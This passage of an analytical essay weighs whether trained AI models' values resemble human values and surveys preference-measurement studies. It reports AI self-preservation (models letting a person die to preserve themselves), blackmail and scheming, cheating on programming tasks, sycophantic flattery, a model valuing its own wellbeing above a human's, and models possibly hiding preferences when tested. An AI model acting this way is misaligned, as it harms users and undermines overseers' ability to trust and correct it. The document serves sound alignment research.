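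If this is right, an AI could learn some compassionate behavior without having a hypothalamus, by imitating people who feel compassion. Byrnes's worry applies most directly to a future system that learns mainly from its own rewards, and less to one that imitates people. Cannell supports his view by citing human-like quirks of the language models of the time, which responded to flattery, were open to suggestion, and could write poems but struggled to multiply large numbers.

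One reader objected that a system can imitate human errors without thinking in a human way. Human thoughts cause some of the text on the internet, so a system could predict that text by modelling the thoughts, but there may be other ways to predict it. Similarly, an actor can give a performance that the audience finds perfect and still not know what to do in an emergency that the script didn't cover.

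To predict internet text well, a model must be able to continue the writing of nurses, fraudsters and murderers, as well as the lines of fictional aliens and machines that want to destroy humanity. Imitation alone therefore gives a model a wide range of roles, some of them outside the human region, without selecting one. Pope similarly says that language models predict text without valuing prediction itself. He reports that when asked to choose texts for their own future training, they choose according to the role in the prompt rather than simply picking the texts that are easiest to predict.

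Later training makes some roles much more likely than others, and developers usually reward the role of a helpful assistant. This probably brings the model's behaviour closer to what people want, but the result depends on that training too. Cannell acknowledges that his argument "does not strongly entail" that powerful AI will share our goals by default. He claims only that it defeats the argument that AI will have alien goals by default. This conclusion is more modest than Pope's and has better evidence.

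### The dispute over alien drives

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that many different preferences could make an AI behave well during training but would lead to very different actions once the AI had more power. For example, it might enjoy playing a friendly character in some situations without caring about the people it talks to. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it vanishingly unlikely that a mature AI's preferences would match ours.

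Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu replied in November 2025 with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI systems and aims eventually to enable the automation of all valuable work. Commenters argued about whether this gives them a motive to play down the danger. One pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares also earn their living from their position, with salaries of $600,000 and $235,000.

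Much of the disagreement is about six kinds of misconduct that Yudkowsky and Soares list as evidence of alien drives:

- A Claude model blackmailed people, schemed and wrote computer worms.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that researchers had constructed.
- Another Claude model regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- The chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".
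- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things. Hitler was human, and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They think the list fits a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones. They add that such behaviour is rare, as it is among people.

They are right that the list is poor evidence for alien drives. A system that has read millions of pages about Hitler could imitate him without any motive unknown to humans. But the list isn't strong evidence for human drives either. Almost any harm a program can do through language has a human precedent, so even an AI with very strange goals might blackmail someone to achieve them. And if the human region includes Hitler's values, an AI inside it could still be extremely dangerous.

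The cheating is the most informative case because it has a likely cause. Training that rewards a program for passing tests also rewards any trick that passes them. Shard theory predicts that such tricks will become more common, and Yudkowsky and Soares predict a gap between what developers imagine they are asking for and what the AI learns. The cheating fits both predictions, because the training may have produced what it rewarded rather than what the developers intended.

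Barnett and colleagues also argue that training shapes values predictably. Like Pope, they distinguish evolution, which can change only genes, from training, which adjusts every weight in a network. They say we can predict that a child raised in a culture where everyone thinks it wrong to lend money at interest will think so too. The example is persuasive for most children in that culture, but the child already has human drives, and Byrnes would say that these explain much of why the child adopts the view. Such values can also give way under pressure. Bankers in medieval Christian Europe found ways to charge interest even though their society condemned it.

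Their other analogy is to a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. It is logically possible that the coworker plans to poison everyone, but we shouldn't believe it without specific evidence. They say we likewise shouldn't assume that a friendly AI has hidden motives. But we trust the coworker because we have known many other people, almost none of whom poisoned anyone. The two sides disagree about whether AIs belong to a similar population, so the analogy is circular.

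AIs do have a track record, as Barnett and colleagues point out. Millions of people use them every day, in many situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. This is evidence against the view that current models constantly act on alien goals. It is weaker evidence about goals that would affect an AI's behavior only if it had far more power. For example, the records of the two board members, Ruth and Karl, would also have shown no problems, because their utilities agreed on every ordinary decision.

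Yudkowsky and Soares point out that current models already behave strangely when they receive exotic inputs, such as prompts designed to defeat their safety training. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody has reason to expect that a superintelligent AI's inputs will be chosen maliciously. That is a fair reply about danger, but the strange responses still matter for similarity, because they suggest that training can make a model agree with people on ordinary inputs without making it agree with them everywhere. Pope notes that humans also break down under extreme conditions, but they do so under torture or starvation, not when they read an odd string of text.

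### Observations that could settle it

If many preferences fit the same training, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, models that differ only in their random starting weights should often end up with different preferences. This prediction could be tested before a superintelligence exists, although Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares make no predictions of that kind.

A laboratory could train 20 models with the same data and rewards but different random starts, then give them some choices like those in their training and others very unlike them, such as who should control a newly discovered planet. We can count a model as close to people if its answers differ from a typical person's no more than another person's do. If all the models choose as people do in the familiar cases, their answers in the unfamiliar ones could show any of four patterns.

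| Are the models close to each other? | Are they close to people? | What the result would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pope's compact set that overlaps the human region |
| No, they differ about as much as people do | Yes | An overlap with humans, but a less compact set |
| Yes | No | A compact set outside the human region |
| No | No | Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that many preferences fit the training |

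In the third pattern, Pope would be right that training leaves little freedom, and Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that the result is alien. Agreement between separately trained models, including what Moschella and colleagues measured, therefore can't settle the dispute unless researchers also compare the models with people.

A model that knows it is being tested might hide its preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares also discount a model's friendly statements, because developers trained it to make them. Researchers would therefore need to study choices that developers had never trained on, made by models that had no sign of being tested. Ideally, they could also read the models' preferences from their weights.

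The growing use of automatically scored tasks offers another test. If human text keeps AIs similar to us, models that learn more from scores and less from people should drift away from human preferences. If they stay close, the learning process itself must contribute more to the similarity than Byrnes thinks. Barnett and colleagues could also strengthen their claim that training shapes values predictably by publishing forecasts before a training run. They would specify a change to the rewards, state which preferences it should produce in unfamiliar situations, and let someone else check the results.

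## What measurements of trained AI models show

Training 20 models that differ only in their random starts would be expensive, and most existing studies rely on questioning models that companies had already released. Most of the studies measure only one of three quantities: how widely models' values vary, how far those values are from human ones, and how many directions the differences take.

### Utilities from forced choices

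Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models' answers are consistent enough with one another to count as preferences. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, since the order can affect the answer.

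They fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ². To predict a choice between x and y, the researchers divide the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

\[
z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}} .
\]

The probability that the AI model chooses x over y is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, where z is the difference between their average utilities divided by the square root of the sum of their variances. If x has an average utility of 1.5, y has 0.5, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When one set of averages and variances also predicts choices not used in the fitting, the model is answering as if it had a single ranking.

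Larger models fitted this description better. The largest ones had circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of the triples that the researchers sampled. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had more similar utilities. They call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping training text causes it.

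This is direct evidence that the spread of models' values shrinks as models improve, but some of the shrinkage may come from the measurement. Suppose two models have the same underlying utilities, but half the variance in each set of fitted utilities is noise. The correlation between the two sets will be about 0.5. If noise makes up only a tenth of the variance for two better models, their correlation will be about 0.9, although their underlying utilities are no more alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that better models answer more consistently, so reduced noise probably explains some of the shrinkage. A fairer test would compare the similarity between two models with the similarity between two separate measurements of the same model.

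Utility convergence among models also doesn't measure how far their values are from people's. The study places models on a map with more than 30 American political figures, based on 150 policy proposals, and most of the models are close together. But politicians have a professional interest in disagreeing, and their answers were supplied by another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the map compares AI models with one AI model's simulation of politicians.

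### How far the answers depend on the setting

The most widely quotable results in *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities N of a good X, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted the curve

\[
U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X .
\]

If goods X and Y have the same slope a, then N units of X are worth as much as M units of Y when

\[
\frac{N}{M} = e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a} .
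\]

With a slope of 1 and a gap of 2.3 between the two constants, the rate is ten to one. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held under changes of phrasing and capitalisation and translation into seven languages. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task the model was doing when it had to choose. Five models made over 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model could reason briefly in that context before answering.

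For a set of 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed much the same in every context, but the order within a category often changed. The exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. They are this unstable partly because, in the formula, a change of only 0.9 in the gap between the constants multiplies the rate by about 2.5 when the slope is 1.

In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, some matters of taste (which country has "better vibes") and some factual (which has a higher life expectancy). Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the two contexts produced different choices for every combination of model, trait and pair of contexts. They found a significant difference in 111 of 300 cases, when chance alone would produce about 15. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its choices least, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed them most. All five models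 favoured rich countries more when the question came without a context than they did on average, so answers to a bare question don't show a model's average across contexts.

These results make the spread harder to measure, because each model covers a region of the value space and two models' regions may overlap. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show that models are less stable than people. A person might also express different opinions in a video blog script and a school essay, because the two formats call for different ones.

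In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise a different objection. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy, and that real preferences should carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when A gets better. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had another AI write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, the versions of a statement about a patient's recovery might range from slight relief to a complete cure. After removing doubtful cases, they had 100 sets of seven versions, counting the original, and compared every version with 30 fixed statements. A model passed on a set and a fixed statement if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

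| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three models did better with time to reason, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one, so coherence didn't simply rise with size. The test is harsh in counting a single small dip as a failure, but lenient in passing a model that rejects all seven steps every time, which produces a flat line. The ladders also rely on an AI judge to decide which version is better, though people reviewed them too.

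Newer models still give predictable answers to ordinary forced choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utilities fitted to seven recent models predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, compared with the 50% expected if answers were random. This is compatible with the failures Ajayi and colleagues found, because a model can rank a fixed list reliably and still respond erratically when one item changes. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) similarly finds that asking moral questions in several phrasings exposes inconsistencies that a single phrasing would hide. The answers therefore support claims about broad agreement between models much better than claims about precise distances.

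### Differences between laboratories

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests to which models respond differently. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Doing as the user asks conflicts with giving sound business advice.

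Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. An automated process scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores and set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 5 and the other six score 2. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

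Some of the differences were between companies. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Other values didn't vary clearly by company, though some models expressed one of them, business effectiveness, 4.5 times as often as others.

This need not contradict utility convergence, because the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* include many easy comparisons, whereas these requests force a choice between two good things. Two doctors who agree that health is better than illness can still disagree about how much to tell a frightened patient. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also gave extra weight to divisive requests when they removed near-duplicates. The 70,000 cases therefore show that models sometimes disagree, but not how often they disagree about ordinary requests or whether they disagree more than people would.

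Some of the disagreement has little to do with values. Claude 4 Opus refused some harmless biology questions, including one from a user who wanted a study plan for synthetic biology. The researchers attribute this to a separate safety filter that Anthropic ran alongside the model. Inferring the model's values from its refusals would therefore measure the filter as well.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), by contrast, reports signs that models have similar values, based on how they resolve everyday dilemmas that people post online. It notes that the evidence comes from forced choices by a limited set of models, and that the one value behind each option was only inferred by GPT-4o.

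### Models beside people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta's researchers, compares people and models on the axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map of national values. Its survey, part of the work behind the public Community Alignment dataset, recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot requests, from a set of 60, and picked the best of four replies to each. For most requests, two of the replies expressed opposite ends of one of the axes, and a third was balanced. For example, one reply to someone struggling with a loss might appeal to their faith, while another might remind them that healing takes time.

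Twenty-one language models wrote their own replies to the same requests, and GPT-4o placed each reply on a map of values. Its placements of the prepared replies matched the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time. People's scores centred on "balanced" but spread into every corner of the map, even within one country. When the models wrote in English, nearly all their scores fell in the corner for secular and self-expression values.

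According to the paper, the models' replies align with only 41% of human preference scores. The researchers got this figure by taking the lowest score that the models reached on each of the two axes and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The models' scores fall within the range of human scores, so on these two axes the models resemble a particular kind of person.

The contrast in spread is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. About 42 of the 60 requests concerned these two axes. If they were split equally, a model's score on each axis is an average of about 21 replies, while a person's is an average of about seven choices. Chance alone would then spread people's scores about 1.7 times as widely as the models' scores. The tasks also differed. People chose what they would like a chatbot to tell them, while the models wrote what they would say. Neither difference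 explains why so many models lean the same way. But the models lean less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some give more traditional replies in Hindi, so a model's position depends partly on the language.

The axes come from surveys of how people differ, so a model whose values include something all humans are indifferent to could appear anywhere on this map, including at its centre.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, drew their list of values from a model's conduct instead of a human questionnaire. They took 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgement. Claude then read these conversations, without any human seeing them, and named the values that the replies expressed. This produced 3,307 values, which the stress test later used. The most common were helpfulness,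 in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness.

All ten of Schwartz's human values have some equivalent on the list. Intellectual and practical values, such as logical coherence, make up a larger share of it than of standard lists of human values. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Claude's work as an assistant, which seems right. A record of what a good librarian says at the desk would also be full of helpfulness and clarity but reveal little about what the librarian wants from life. Claude also adapted to its users, expressing the same value as the user in 20.1% of cases when it supported the user's values and in 1.2% when it strongly resisted them.

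The study found that people's values were more varied than Claude's, but it recorded a person's value only if the person stated it, while it recorded Claude's values even if a reply only implied them. Ordinary English labels also make strange values hard to detect. If an odd preference led Claude to end its advice in a particular way, the study would probably label it with a familiar word such as "thoroughness". The results are good evidence that Claude's everyday conduct can be described in human terms, but weak evidence about how far its values are from human values.

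### Counting the directions

Two studies seem to bear on how few directions account for the variation in values. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 550,000 pairs of chatbot replies, with the better reply in each pair marked by a person or an AI. They used a neural network to turn each reply into a list of numbers, 2,048 in the smaller of their two networks. They subtracted the rejected reply's list from the preferred reply's list and looked for the directions in which these differences vary most.

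Each direction can be used to score replies. The direction with the most variation performed best overall, while others did well on particular qualities. One direction correctly picked the more humorous reply 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary scorer trained on the same data. Most of the best directions were among the first 40, and using more than 100 did not improve results further.

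It is tempting to conclude that human preferences have between 40 and 100 dimensions. But the method finds its directions almost without using the preferences. It works from the average of zzᵀ, where z is the difference between the two lists and zᵀ is the same list written as a row. If someone had preferred the other reply, z would become −z, and

\[
(-z)(-z)^{\mathsf T} = zz^{\mathsf T} .
\]

Reversing every choice in the dataset would therefore give the same directions. Reversing only some of them would affect the directions only by changing the average difference, which the method subtracts at the start. The directions mainly describe how chatbot replies differ from one another, as the network represents them. People's preferences come in later, when the researchers set the weight of each direction.

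Luo and colleagues also tried 100 random directions. With the smaller network and five examples of each kind of preference to learn from, these reached 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for the 100 directions they had extracted and 71% for the single ordinary scorer. Much of the improvement over the single scorer therefore came from having many scorers to combine. The study can help engineers adapt a chatbot to its user, but it doesn't count the directions in which people's values differ or measure models' own values.

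Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, compared the raw version of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with a version that its developers had tuned to be a good assistant. He gave both versions 80 pairs of replies that people had ranked, copied the internal activity of one layer at a time from the tuned version into the raw one, and measured how much more probable the preferred reply became. Copying layers in the middle of the network had by far the largest effect. For one of these layers, copying only the four main components of the activity had slightly more effect than copying all of it (161.6 against 160.3 on his scale).

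The paper is unclear about how much of the activity these four components account for. The text gives about 15% of the variance, but a table lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986. Chaudhury stresses that he tested one pair of models on part of one dataset. Even if the result holds generally, it describes only the change from one version of a model to another. Such a change can be simple even if a whole population of models differs in thousands of ways.

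### One network, several characters

All these measurements describe the character a model presents by default, but the same network can present others. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model for four replies that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one reply that put security first rose from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently already express those values, so the narrow spread of their usual replies understates what the networks can produce.

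A more dramatic example is emergent misalignment, in which training on bad code can turn a helpful model malicious. The same training method can produce a wider range of characters than the released assistants show, so those assistants may cluster partly because companies choose which characters to release.

Researchers can find a direction that controls such a change by averaging the network's activity while it plays one character and subtracting its average activity while it plays another. Chaudhury did something similar with preferred and rejected replies. Copying the difference in activity between the two into the raw model made the preferred replies more probable, and copying the activity for the rejected replies made them less probable.

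Ajayi and colleagues review other research on such characters and report that the characters correspond to stable patterns inside the network that connect surprisingly different aspects of behaviour. That would explain how training a model on bad code can lead it to give bad medical advice. If a network represents malice as a trait of a whole character, training that strengthens the trait in one setting will strengthen it in others.

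A direction that changes a model's character is only one of the model's directions. Researchers find such directions because they look for traits that people have words for, such as honesty or malice. A trait may also be very complicated even though a single direction represents it, as with "elephant".

### From answers to actions

A model's stated preferences matter most if they predict what it will do. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is well above chance when there are many options. However, these answers are still statements rather than actions.

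In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews other comparisons that also found large gaps between what models say they value and how they choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between the accurate utilities it estimates and how models behave in experiments.

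A gap between a model's stated preferences and its behavior could hide or exaggerate how much its values differ from people's. A model might give humane answers because its training rewarded them but act on other values, or it might give odd answers about the value of a life and never act on them. Distances between value systems estimated from stated preferences therefore have an error of unknown size and direction. People's stated values have the same problem, but we know more about how people behave.

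### A study that would measure more

Nearly all the models in these studies have similar architectures and learned mostly from human writing, so even perfect agreement between them would not be evidence about minds that came about in another way. A better study would include models with different random starting weights, models with unusual architectures, agents trained only on automatic scores with no human text, and people from many countries.

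Agents that can't read need a test without words. Researchers could build a simulated island and give every participant, human or machine, a limited number of moves to change it. A program would generate the starting positions by varying everything it could, including how much food the inhabitants have, the colours of the roofs, the number of stones in each pile and the order in which the lamps go out. A person writing a questionnaire is unlikely to ask about piles of stones, but this test would show whether a model regularly used moves to arrange them in threes when it could have fed the inhabitants instead.

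Participants have few moves, so the test records what they give up for an outcome, which is closer to action than a choice between two sentences. People and models may not care much about imaginary islanders, so some of the consequences should be real. For instance, the researchers could promise donations that depend on the island's final state, and then make them. They would also have to repeat the test under several descriptions of the task, including some that gave no sign it was a test.

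Repetition would allow a correction for noise as well. If each measurement contains independent errors of the same size, the average squared distance between two participants is too large by the average squared distance between two measurements of one participant. Suppose the squared distance is 10 between a person and a model, 6 between two people, and 2 between two measurements of the same participant. The corrected ratio of distances is

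\[
\sqrt{\frac{10-2}{6-2}} \approx 1.41,
\]

where the uncorrected figure would be 1.29. To count directions, the researchers could look for the smallest number that predicts the participants' choices on new islands. They should do this separately for people, for language models and for the other agents, so that the largest group doesn't decide the answer.

Even this study would cover only agents that someone can recruit or build, and only the things the program can vary. An agent whose only final goal was to prove theorems would have no reason to prefer one island to another, so the analysis would place it close to an agent that wanted nothing.
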